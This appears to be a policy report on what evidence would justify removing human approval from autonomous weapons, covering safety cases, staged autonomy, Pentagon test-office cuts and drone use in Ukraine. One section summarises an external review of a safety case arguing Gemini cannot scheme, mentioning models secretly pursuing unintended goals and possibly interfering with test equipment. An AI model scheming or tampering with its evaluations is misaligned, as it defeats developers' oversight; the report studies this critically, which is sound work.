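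For weapons, the best earlier evidence would come from the same sensor and nearly the same software, used against similar targets in similar terrain. Success in another war is weaker evidence, and a chatbot's good record with office work is very little evidence that it can recognise a missile launcher. Before the new trials begin, an independent tester should decide how much each piece of evidence counts.

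### Waymo's record, and why war offers nothing like it

The fullest public comparison between an autonomous machine and humans comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By its own analysis, they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower than for human drivers.

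Injury crashes were 90% lower in San Francisco but 65% lower in Los Angeles, partly because human drivers crashed much more often in San Francisco. A single national figure would have hidden this difference, just as a single error rate for a weapon would hide the difference between its error rates in a desert and in a town.

Waymo adjusted the human figures to make them comparable with its own. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so the company raised the human injury rate. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It acknowledges that no comparison is perfect and that the rate of unreported crashes may differ between cities. These adjustments don't account for all of the improvement. Without the increase for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would still be about 2.6 per million miles, nearly four times Waymo's.

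The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes in an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that drivers must report to police than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a longer period and a different kind of crash.

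Even this record is slightly shorter than the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated as the minimum for deaths alone. The cars built up the record over several years, so it almost certainly combines many versions of the software. Analysts also point out that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo treats the crash record as a check after the fact and relies on a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready.

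War lacks almost everything that made this comparison possible. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, but an armed force may not know how many civilian vehicles its drones examined and left alone, unless the drones record every one and someone later checks what they were. A wrongful strike may go unrecognised for months, or for ever, if nobody can reach the site, whereas a crash is obvious to the people in it and American law requires Waymo to report it. There is also no public record of the human error rate for air strikes comparable to the crash rates that police records provide for each city.

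Conditions also change much faster in war than on San Francisco's streets. The front line moves, and the enemy studies the weapon, whereas very few people try to make a robotaxi crash. Combat data can be valuable, especially for showing how the enemy has adapted, but it usually comes in small amounts from unusual conditions. For example, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in 2003, and two were wrongful. At 95% confidence, that is consistent with a long-run rate of wrongful engagements anywhere between about 2% and 52%.

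## What evidence would justify removing human approval, and in what steps?

Officials could justify removing human approval only for a specific version of a weapon, type of target and kind of place, and only after the weapon had performed well under closer supervision. They would need a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the weapon is safe enough for that use. Testers could probably gather most of the evidence for an interceptor that shoots down drones over open sea, but they could not do so for a drone that attacks fighters in a town, because nobody can reliably establish afterwards who was a fighter.

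### How a safety case works

Suppose a navy wants its interceptors to fire without a human approving each shot. Its safety case would contain four things:

1. A claim about what is safe, where, and how safe. For example, version 3.2 of the interceptor, launched from a warship into a ten-kilometre zone closed to friendly aircraft, will make less than one wrongful engagement per ship per year.
2. An argument that connects the claim to the evidence. The interceptor can tell drones from other aircraft, it cannot attack outside the zone, and the crew can call it off.
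3. Evidence for each step of the argument, such as range trials, recorded radar tracks and tests of the software that enforces the boundary.
4. Known doubts, which engineers call defeaters. For instance, a small crewed aircraft might fly slowly enough to look like a drone. The navy has to answer each doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the risk and explain why.

Writing the argument down exposes gaps that a test score can hide. If every trial took place in calm weather, someone has to explain why the results would hold in a storm, and a reviewer can challenge the explanation.

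### How reviewers attack one

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) critically examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini had done badly on tests of each. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter developers' tendency to look for evidence that confirms their own case.

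They first examined the claim and found it too vague to check. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether the "model" included its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A claim that a drone is "safe in urban areas" would be vague in the same ways.

The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's argument, which assumed that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless they are extremely stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike passed through the normal controls and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything.

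The evidence was also narrower than it looked, because nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model had to notice that it needed to change a configuration file. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably behave this way, and weakly supported the broad claim that it lacked the awareness to be dangerous. Testing a weapon against the same decoy in 11 colours would produce similarly narrow evidence.

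Finally, they wrote "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the original conclusion does not follow. One is that product tests alone cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. The version in use may differ from the version that passed. The test equipment may be faulty, or the model may have interfered with it. Managers may weaken the controls under commercial pressure, and staff may lack the skill to spot problems or the freedom to report them. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine therefore require evidence about the organisation as well as the product. In a weapon's safety case, good recognition scores would be weak evidence of safety if a squadron could load an untested update or a commander could quietly widen the permitted area.

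The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the case to make any decision or had published it as research. They acknowledge that their ratings of the evidence are judgements. But the faults they found in the claim and the tests are clear from DeepMind's own text, and they found them in about four person-months of work.

### What a decision-maker would need to see

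No existing rule requires everything in the table below. Directive 3000.09 requires parts of it, and a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would add more. The rest combines what is known about how these weapons fail, how supervisors miss errors, and what tests can show.

| Evidence | What would count | What existing rules ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Named places, times, target types, weather and software version | Directive 3000.09 requires the weapon to keep to the commander's limits on time and area. The finer detail is a proposal |
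| Error bound against a human baseline | A ceiling on the rate of wrongful engagements, lower than the rate for well-supported human reviewers | Nothing. The directive asks for "sufficient confidence" without a figure or a comparison |
| Independent adversarial tests | Attacks by a red team that works for neither the developer nor the service buying the weapon | The directive requires realistic tests against an adapting enemy, but not an outside team |
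| Limits and stop commands that hold when links fail | Trials with jamming, false navigation signals and a failed main computer | The directive requires a weapon that cannot keep to its limits to break off or ask. It has no separate rule for lost links |
| Usable records | Sensor data, software version and reason for each selection, and what the human saw | The directive requires auditable technology. The Senate draft would require records of target selection |
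| Incident reporting | Every wrongful engagement and near miss, alongside the number of attacks | The directive requires monitoring for weapons that had senior review. The Senate draft would add a database |
| Fresh approval after each update | The new version repeats the relevant tests, and an official signs again | The directive requires safety checks after each change, but new senior review only if the change is substantial |

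The Senate draft is the most specific on control and records. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to have a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The records would help investigators most if they could also replay a decision on the same software version, since they could not learn from a log entry like "launcher, 97%" why the weapon mistook a lorry for a launcher.

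Tests should include cutting the communication link at the worst moment, after the weapon has selected a target and before it strikes. A weapon that flies home safely when it loses contact on patrol may behave differently when it is diving at a target.

Much of the approval process for an update could be automated, since every recorded case can be rerun on the new version overnight. An official would still have to sign off on it, so that nobody could introduce a new targeting model as routine maintenance.

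### Would a programme office know to ask for this?

Much of this evidence depends on decisions a buyer makes years before the weapon enters service. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether Pentagon guidance would lead a buyer to make those decisions. They used a hypothetical targeting system that combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence and recommends targets to a human. They followed it through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, and rated the guidance on five subjects.

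Only testing had explicit guidance, and only because supplementary documents from the Pentagon's AI office fill gaps in the core instructions. A team that overlooked those documents might test the system like ordinary software. Guidance was partial on the other four subjects:

- **Training data.** Programmes must plan how to protect data and secure the rights to it, but no standard document has to specify where the data came from or how good its labels are.
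- **Traceability.** Nothing clearly requires a record of which data, model and settings went into each release. After a bad strike, investigators might be unable to tell a coding flaw from poisoned training data.
- **Updates.** The guidance calls for monitoring but sets no standard triggers for retraining or re-approval, so an office could treat a new model as an ordinary software update.
- **Human oversight.** Ethical principles are plentiful, but no fixed review checks that a human can override the system before development goes ahead.

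For comparison, Lugo and Davis followed an ordinary flight-planning program through the same process and found the guidance generally sufficient, so the gaps seem to come from the demands of AI. Lugo and Davis recommend adding a branch for AI programmes to the existing pathway that would require documents on training data and on the conditions for retraining or returning to an earlier version.

The study is limited because one author, who has worked in defence acquisition, made all the ratings. It also used a hypothetical system and examined planning documents, not how real offices use them. Its list of principal documents omits Directive 3000.09, which would impose further duties on a weapon. The findings fit decision-support software best, since the hypothetical system was of that kind and the directive appears not to cover such software.

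### Four stages

An armed force could reduce human approval in stages, each producing the evidence for the next. No existing rule sets out the stages below.

| Stage | Who decides | Test for entering | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Humans, who do not see the machine's choices | The weapon passes range and simulator tests within its stated limits | It breaks its limits, or its records are incomplete |
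| Approval of each strike | The machine proposes and a human approves | Its error rate in the silent trial is below a ceiling set in advance | Reviewers miss too many planted errors, or the machine starts making a new kind of error |
| Veto period | The machine announces an attack and waits for a fixed time, during which a human can refuse | The machine alone errs less often than well-supported reviewers, who catch planted errors within the waiting time | Vetoes arrive too late, or a wrongful engagement occurs |
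| Autonomy within narrow limits | The machine, in a place and period and against a target type that a human has set | Its choices stay accurate before any veto, and its limits hold under jamming | A wrongful engagement, a breach of limits, a new enemy trick, or results that nobody can check |

In the silent trial, the software runs beside a human team on real missions and records what it would have attacked. Because both work on the same cases, an unusually difficult week affects both. Investigators then use new evidence to settle the disagreements. They should also check a sample of the agreements, because humans and software that rely on the same outdated database can both identify the wrong building as a target.

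When humans approve strikes, the number of wrongful attacks understates the machine's errors, because humans refuse some of its wrong proposals. If a system proposes 50 wrong targets and humans refuse 45, only five wrongful attacks occur, but all 50 would have occurred without human approval. Testers assessing whether the system can operate with less human approval therefore have to count its wrong proposals as well as its wrongful attacks.

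A distracted officer delays an attack when each strike needs approval, but lets it go ahead during a veto period. A broken radio link has the same effect unless the weapon treats the loss of contact as a refusal. The waiting time has to be long enough for a real check, even when several announcements arrive together. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and the weapon waits 30 seconds, the officer cannot finish checking before the attack goes ahead.

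Officials should set the triggers for restoring human approval before anyone has a reason to ignore them. A single wrongful engagement should return the weapon to human approval while investigators look for the cause. It would not prove that the weapon had missed its standard, since even a weapon that errs on average once in 10,000 attacks has a 39% chance of at least one error in 5,000. A second trigger could end the weapon's permission to attack without human approval altogether. If the permitted rate is one in 1,000, a weapon with exactly that error rate would have four or more wrongful engagements in 1,000 attacks only about 2% of the time.

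An armed force can restore human approval only if it still has people who can review targets. If it disbands its reviewers when a weapon becomes autonomous and the weapon later proves faulty, it would have to keep using the weapon or go without it. It should keep a trained team that regularly identifies targets without the software.

### Which cases should go to a human?

An armed force could also have humans approve only the doubtful cases. The rule that picks out those cases needs its own test, because it determines which errors no human will see. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for business agents. Most of the team work at Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, but the study does not involve weapons. In its main example, agents read hospital records and answer questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within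 48 hours of a scan.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent on sample cases, recording each answer, the agent's stated confidence and whether the answer was right.
2. Use some of the cases to find the cheapest rule that reaches a target reliability, such as sending every answer below a certain confidence to a clinician.
3. Freeze the rule.
4. Apply it to cases that played no part in choosing it. The rule passes only if the lower end of the margin of error meets the target.

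If the rule fails, the developer may not adjust it and try again on the same cases. A changed rule needs new ones.

Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 agents on 750 cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of its cases, but Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. This difference isn't visible from accuracy alone, because the amount of review an agent needs also depends on how well its stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

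The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

where *c* is the share of cases the machine handles alone, *a* is its accuracy on those cases, and *h* is the share of the remaining cases that human reviewers get right. Suppose targeting software handles 80% of cases alone and gets 99% of them right, while reviewers get 90% of the rest right. Together they are right 97.2% of the time. If the target is 97%, the arrangement meets it only if reviewers are right at least 89% of the time, before allowing for any margin of error. Chatrath and colleagues recommend stating this break-even figure whenever a buyer has assumed the reviewers' accuracy without measuring it. An armed force could compare the figure with how its own officers do on planted errors.

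Moving the method to weapons would be difficult. A target of 76% is far too low, and the simple score counts a missed target and a wrongful attack as equally bad. The framework allows a separate limit on severe errors, which a weapon would certainly need. The statistics are also valid only if future cases resemble the sample. An enemy who learned which decoys the software labels with high confidence could get them past the human check every time.

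In the hospital study, many rules could be tested on the same saved answers because the human looked at them only after the agent had finished. The same method works for a silent trial, but not for a drone in flight, because the target may move while the drone waits for a reply. Testers would have to test each rule in a separate flight or simulation.

### An interceptor over open sea

The interceptor fires at an uncrewed machine in an area with few civilians. If an operator supervised it, it would probably fall under the Pentagon's exemption from senior review for ship defences that fire only at objects, so a navy could field it with much less evidence than the table above lists.

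Most of that evidence can be collected. A silent trial would work particularly well, because the rate of wrongful attacks depends on how the software treats harmless traffic, which ships encounter often. Suppose each ship's sensors pick up 200 harmless aircraft, birds and friendly drones a day. To keep expected wrongful attacks to one per ship per year, the software could make at most one mistake per 73,000 harmless tracks. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 219,000 such tracks without an error. One ship would need three years to record them, and a fleet of 30 would need about 37 days. The trial would actually need more tracks than this, because repeated ones, such as a helicopter that passes every morning, soon stop adding new information.

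Investigators can usually establish what each track really was from flight plans, air traffic records and the crews of friendly aircraft. They would learn of most fatal mistakes quickly, since someone would report a missing aircraft. The navy can measure how many hostile drones the interceptor misses by flying target drones at a test ship while a red team jams its links and feeds it false signals.

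A veto period is also practical against slow drones. One flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes four minutes to cover ten kilometres, so the interceptor could wait 30 seconds and still have time to attack. A fast missile would not leave time for this wait, and intercepting one would need a separate safety case.

Some doubts would remain, because the enemy will build drones that the software has never seen and may make them look like civilian aircraft. Tracks recorded in peacetime may also not represent wartime traffic, when rescue helicopters fly unusual routes through a crowded sky. The Patriot losses of 2003 came from such a mixture of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles. The navy could narrow its claim by requiring human approval for anything large enough to carry a person and by activating the interceptor only during an attack. With those limits, autonomy could plausibly pass the tests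 for the last stage. Permission to operate without human approval would not extend to the same interceptor near a busy port.

### A drone that hunts fighters in a town

The second weapon would search streets and attack enemy fighters without approval for each strike. Its claim is hard even to write, because fighters may wear ordinary clothes and civilians may carry rifles. Someone who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be surrendering or badly wounded. The software has to judge conduct and circumstances from a few seconds of video.

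Suppose 50 fighters are hiding among 9,950 civilians, and the drone's software flags 90% of the fighters and one in 1,000 of the civilians. It would flag 45 fighters and about ten civilians, so 18% of its attacks would be wrongful. To keep wrongful attacks below 1%, the software could flag only about one civilian in 22,000. Showing such a rate would take roughly 66,000 independent trials without an error, each on a person testers knew to be a civilian.

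Nobody has a reliable way to get those labels in a war. If intelligence officers label the recordings, the trial measures how often the software agrees with the officers. If they wrongly labelled a man as a fighter and the software chose him too, that would count as a success. A silent trial has the same weakness, because usually nobody later confirms the status of the people the human team attacked or left alone. Investigators may be unable to enter the town, and witnesses may have fled or have reasons to lie. For the same reasons, officials would struggle to measure the human error rate to compare with the machine's.

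Testers could still use a mock town with actors to check whether the drone recognises raised hands, stays away from a marked clinic, stays within its boundary, and stops when someone jams it. They could also measure how often it confuses a rifle with a tool. If it failed any of these tests, there would be no case for removing human approval. But the tests would not show how it treats thousands of residents whose habits the actors never learned, or fighters who have studied what makes it hold fire.

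Proportionality also requires a judgement that has no agreed correct answer. Two military lawyers may disagree about whether a strike on a fighter beside a family would be proportionate. Testers could check whether the drone counts bystanders accurately, but they would have trouble defining an error rate for the decision whether to strike.

On present evidence, this weapon should go no further than human approval of each strike. Even that stage would require results from range tests, and reviewers with enough time and independent sources of information. The software could still warn an operator who had missed a child or a raised hand. Letting software stop an attack requires less evidence than letting it start one, because there is usually time to look again after a mistaken refusal. However, a mistaken refusal can also let a fighter escape and kill someone later.

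### Who would judge?

The developer knows the system best and should write most of the safety case. But because the developer and the armed service both want the weapon to pass, an independent body has to run or supervise the tests, and reviewers with security clearance should look for flaws in the argument before senior officials sign. The US Congress created such a body, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because, according to CBS News, the Pentagon had no clear and independent view of how its weapons performed in realistic conditions. The Senate committee's draft would make this office responsible for confirming that autonomous weapons work against an adapting enemy.

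The office has since lost most of its staff. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross said in an August letter that the office's budget was cut by almost 80% (U.S. Senate, 2026). The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. It had roughly one authorised civilian post for every two programmes before the order and one for every six after it.

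Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Some programmes left the oversight list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know. Testers of an autonomous weapon would need to know electronic warfare, which includes jamming, and Breaking Defense lists it among the gaps in expertise.

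The office also lost its outside analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that managed its test data, and for about two months staff had no proper access to that data. The office's remaining staff told GAO that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The drop in staff and the interruption in data access are on record, but the claim about risk comes from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and GAO's summary does not link any failure in the field to the cuts.

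Faster procurement adds to the problem. The "middle tier" route lets the armed services develop and field weapons quickly by skipping some of the usual steps, and some of the office's staff worry that the services could use it to avoid operational testing. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programmes, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). GAO asks Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

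Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By July 31, 2026, it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) describes the objections from Congress in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The U.S. House of Representatives published the negotiated 2027 defence bill in December. Section 212 covers the availability of those reports and the office's deputy directors, whose senior civilian posts the reorganisation had abolished. Public summaries would matter a great deal for autonomous weapons, because it is easy to overrate a safety case that only its supporters can read.

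Review takes time that the office no longer has. The DeepMind review took four person-months for a single round. At that rate, reviewing one weapon whose software changed every month would occupy four people full time. Later rounds would probably go faster, because reviewers could focus on what had changed, but a classified weapon with live trials would be harder to review than a published paper.

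Other bodies could take on part of the work. The services' own test agencies have ranges and specialists, but they belong to the organisations that want the weapons. The 2026 defence act created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the committee will write policy on evaluating advanced AI, which is a different job from examining one drone's test results. The most direct solution seems to be to rebuild the test office and have outside reviewers check the argument, with neither the developer nor the service allowed to choose them. Until the office has enough staff for this, the senior officials who sign the approval would depend heavily on evidence from the people who want the weapon.

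## Does wartime pressure justify removing human approval sooner?

War gives armed forces strong reasons to automate more of an attack. Most of those reasons support letting software steer a weapon to a target that a human has chosen, or shoot down incoming drones, and are much weaker as reasons to let software choose people to kill. By late 2026 both Ukraine and Russia were using software to steer drones through jamming. Russia had also begun trying drones that appear to pick their final target on their own, and one of them killed three civilians.

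### The case for moving faster

CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Nearly all of them need a link to an operator, who uses it to fly the drone, identify the target and attack. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link. If every strike needs approval over that link, an enemy with enough jammers can stop the strikes. Operators look for gaps in the jamming, which *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes as a cat-and-mouse game. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio link, but the cable limits their range.

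The problem is worst for moving targets far behind the front. An army without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of radio relays can send long-range drones only to fixed places whose coordinates it already knows, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian guidance systems. A drone that chose its own targets could find and attack supply lorries where no operator could contact it. The study gives this as a reason Russia is working towards full autonomy.

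Attacks can also come faster than people can respond. Suppose 20 jet-powered drones approach a city together at 500 kilometres an hour, and the defenders can fire at them only in the last ten kilometres. The drones cover that distance in 72 seconds, so one person approving every shot would have less than four seconds for each drone.

Crews are also scarce. CSIS counts three to six people behind each small attack drone, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike. Flying 1,000 drones at once would therefore take 3,000 to 6,000 people, many of them within range of the enemy. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible, saying "That is how we save the lives of our soldiers" (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops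 wherever possible*).

The last argument comes from CSIS, which warns that Russia learns from every engagement and that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," it says. An army that waits for perfect evidence may lose soldiers in dangerous situations where it could have sent a machine, or fail to protect a city from drones that a faster defence would have stopped.

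These drawbacks are real, and anyone who defends human approval has to take them into account. But CSIS wants the United States to experiment on its own training grounds and in exercises, "in environments the United States controls". That supports testing sooner and more often. Such testing would fit the silent trial in the staged path described earlier, in which software records what it would have attacked while humans make the decisions. Jamming is also a limited argument for removing human approval, because an operator can often choose the target before the link fails and let software finish the flight.

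### What Ukraine has fielded

Ukraine uses terminal guidance on a large scale in its small first-person-view (FPV) attack drones. The operator picks a target in the drone's camera feed, and software steers the drone into it, even if the link drops. TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes 14 to 18 seconds, so the operator's decision is still recent when the drone strikes.

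DroneXL (2026) reports that such guidance was standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025, when The Fourth Law's modules cost around $70. About 20 brigades used TFL-1, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Larger fixed-wing drones followed. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 they relentlessly attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front.

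The published hit rates are much weaker evidence than the scale of use. In an early test of TFL-1, all ten launches hit, and army units asked for 30 more modules. But a drone with a true hit rate of 74% would also score ten out of ten about once in 20 such tests. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports the makers' claim that the module makes a drone two to four times as effective. If "effective" means the share of drones that hit, a fourfold gain is possible only where ordinary drones hit 25% of the time or less. Nobody appears to have published an independent hit rate for drones with or without the module.

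Ukraine has gone further in trials. In the New York Times interview *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot, using it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. He said Ukraine had not mass-produced it. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) relays a New Scientist account of a test in about 2024 in which drones may have found and killed soldiers by themselves. That account rests on the word of a Ukrainian developer.

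Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* reported in October that, according to Ukrainian soldiers, humans still decide whether to attack in everyday use. Both accounts can be true if the soldiers were describing normal missions and Fedorov was describing an experiment.

### What Russia has fielded

The best evidence about Russia comes from a strike on Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian-held city, on July 6, 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, sets out how Ukrainian investigators think the attack worked:

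1. An operator programmed a cheap drone called a Molniya to fly to a particular petrol station.
2. The drone compared the view from its camera with stored images of the ground to stay on course.
3. Near the station, software on a small Nvidia computer was meant to pick the final target, probably a propane tank, from the types of object it had learned to recognise.

The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching a tank. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

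The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The data on the drone's computer was unencrypted, and investigators said the code listed the kinds of target the drone was meant to attack. These findings come from one side in the war, but reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were.

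The published evidence does not settle whether the drone "chose" its target. If it could attack only the tanks at that station, a human had arguably selected the target, and the drone was close to a missile whose seeker picks the exact point to hit. If it would have attacked any propane tank it recognised on the way, the software selected the target. The deaths are poor evidence of bad target recognition, because a human sent the drone to the station and it then failed to steer around a building.

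Russian and Ukrainian officials both describe wider use of AI targeting. Yunus-bek Yevkurov, a Russian deputy defence minister, said in August that the army was making more use of AI modules that find and hit targets themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). He had just discussed interceptor drones, so some of these modules may be for air defence. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), published by the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Russia had overtaken Ukraine and that Russian software could recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon. Both men have reason to exaggerate, since Yevkurov speaks for the Russian military and Beskrestnov wants more money for drones. But if Beskrestnov is right about the software, it could mistake an armed guard or a farmer with a shotgun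 for a soldier.

CSIS has said both that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Zaporizhzhia strike suggests that the truth lies between the two. Russia has used drones in combat that seem to make the final choice without a link, and Ukraine says these trials began in May. Neither army has been shown to routinely use drones that search an area and attack any suitable target they find. Even so, the position has changed quickly since March 2025, when Bondar, interviewed by Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, quoted Ukrainian soldiers who said they were "so far from real killer robots".

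### What a combat record can show

Only combat can fully show whether a drone survives real jamming, how many drones an army loses, and how often they hit something. If an army flew guided and unguided drones against similar targets in the same week, it could measure the benefit of guidance better than on any test range.

Such figures go out of date quickly because the enemy adapts. In late September 2026 Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). Ten weeks later the figure was 80%, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026), though the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, still called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us". Success rates can also fall. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*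 reported that the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, went through a "long and steep decline" in effectiveness before it showed signs of recovery.

None of these figures measures wrongful attacks. A hit rate counts the drones that struck what they aimed at, whether or not it was a lawful target. Molfar and AIN suggest that even if the software erred 25% of the time, the number of cheap drones would make up for it. The 25% is hypothetical, but the reasoning shows how an army can count an error only as the loss of a drone worth a few hundred dollars, even if that drone hit a bus.

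Investigators could reconstruct the Zaporizhzhia strike because it happened in a city under Ukrainian control, with wreckage, emergency crews and reporters at the scene. Ukraine has no such access to the sites of its own strikes behind Russian lines. A drone with no link to an operator cannot send back video of what it hit, so Russian engineers would need a second drone, satellite pictures or Ukrainian news reports to find out. The most autonomous weapons may therefore leave the poorest records, which weakens the claim that Russia learns from every engagement.

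Even a complete record covers only the places where the weapon fought, so it does not show how often the weapon's attacks would be wrongful in a place with more civilians. Analysts describe the front in Ukraine as a strip more than 18 miles wide where drones from either side can kill anyone who moves. If a drone there encountered 900 enemy soldiers and 100 other people, and its software flagged 90% of the soldiers and 1% of the others, it would flag 810 soldiers and one other person. Only about one attack in 800 would be wrongful. In the town from the earlier example, with 50 fighters among 9,950 civilians, the same software would flag 45 fighters and about 100 civilians, so more than two-thirds of its attacks would be wrongful.

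This gap distorts the argument about delay. Suppose fielding a weapon six months early would save 60 soldiers but cause 27 more wrongful attacks than a fully tested version. The army would have a fair idea of how many soldiers it had saved but might never learn how many additional wrongful attacks it had caused.

### The American build-up

The Pentagon is preparing to buy and use uncrewed weapons on a much larger scale. It set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 to replace Replicator, an earlier effort to acquire drones, and gave it $225 million. For the 2027 financial year it asked Congress for roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much, according to CSIS. If Congress grants the request, much of the money would presumably buy drones that humans still control.

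Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a larger organisation, Autonomous Warfare Command, on September 30, 2026. It would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the timetable in a memo of November 30:

- by December 4, 2026, send instructions to the forces, including orders to the services on careers in robotics;
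- by December 31, discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress;
- by January 7, 2027, send President Trump a nominee for commander;
- by October 1, 2027, reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can begin to do its job.

Creating a full combatant command requires legislation. If Congress does not pass it, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

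The October deadline applies to a headquarters, and the timetable doesn't require it to remove human approval from any weapon. But a new command with a deadline and a large budget will want results, and Secretary Hegseth's January AI memo put speed first. Hegseth has also cut the independent test office to save an estimated $300 million a year, about 0.6% of the $54 billion requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. If the Pentagon can request that much to move faster, it can afford the testers, so at least in the American case lack of money is a poor excuse for skipping tests.

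### What haste can cost the side that hurries

Senator Ruben Gallego made the military case against rushing in a June 12 letter to Hegseth (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict American bases or flights over their territory. An enemy could provoke such an incident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

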